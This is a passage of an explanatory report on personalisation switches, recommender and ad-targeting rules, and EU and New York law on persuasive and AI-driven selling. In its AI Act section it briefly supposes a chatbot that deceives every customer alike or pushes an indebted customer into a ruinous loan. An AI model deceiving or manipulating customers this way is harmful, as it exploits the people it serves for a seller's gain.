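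### Switching personalisation off

An off switch for personalisation changes the message itself, which a notice can't do. How much the message changes depends on what the switch covers. ChatGPT's switch, for example, still allows adverts based on the current conversation. Most switches also use one setting for both the choice of item and the argument made for it. A runner who wants to see shoes in her size but doesn't want a sales pitch written for her would need two separate controls.

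People who switch off personalised items may lose something they value. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some, it replaced targeted adverts with untargeted ones, which sharply reduced clicks on adverts and, in the long run, use of Facebook. For others, it hid 82% of adverts, which increased their time on the site by only 6%. The researchers conclude that targeting shows people adverts that suit them better. Alibaba customers also had to search more when the company stopped using their data.

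People should lose much less by switching off personalised arguments, since a good generic explanation of a product is often just as persuasive and informative. But for the same reason, switching them off protects people less than they might expect.

### What the law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. This gives people some control over whether the items they see are personalised, but platforms can leave profiling on by default, and the rule doesn't limit how persuasively they describe what they recommend.

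The same law covers all three kinds of notice to some extent for adverts. Online platforms must label each advert, identify who paid for it and give the main criteria they used to choose its audience. They may not target adverts using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, and they may not show children adverts based on profiling. Extraversion and openness are not on the list of sensitive data, so an advertiser can still match holiday adverts to adults' personalities if it complies with the EU's general data protection rules. Those rules let people object to a company using their data for direct marketing, including profiling, and the company must then stop.

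Political advertisers face stricter limits under a separate regulation that has applied since October 2025. They can use personal data to target online political adverts only if they collected it from the person herself and she explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Profiling with sensitive data is forbidden even with consent. Meta and Google responded by no longer running political adverts in the EU.

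This regulation directly restricts microtargeting, including psychological targeting based on data from other sources. It does much less to restrict a generic message that persuades everybody. It also would not usually cover an ordinary chatbot's answer to a voter's question about a policy, unless somebody were using the chatbot to campaign.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the argument itself. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans apply whether or not the system uses personal data, so they could cover a chatbot that deceives every customer in the same way. But the threshold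 of significant harm excludes most everyday selling. A chatbot probably wouldn't break the law by steering a reader to a slightly worse e-book, though it might by pushing an indebted customer into a ruinous loan.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could address some of the practices in between. In its 2024 review of consumer law, the European Commission criticised companies that use personalisation to exploit vulnerabilities such as financial problems or a negative state of mind. The Commission planned to propose the act in the last quarter of 2026, according to its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could bind any company.

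Since November 2025, a New York state law has generally required businesses to disclose, next to a price, that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Customers who see the notice know that others may be paying less and can compare prices elsewhere, but they can't learn from it which data the business used or what others pay. The requirement doesn't apply if a business charges everyone the same price and personalises only the argument for buying.
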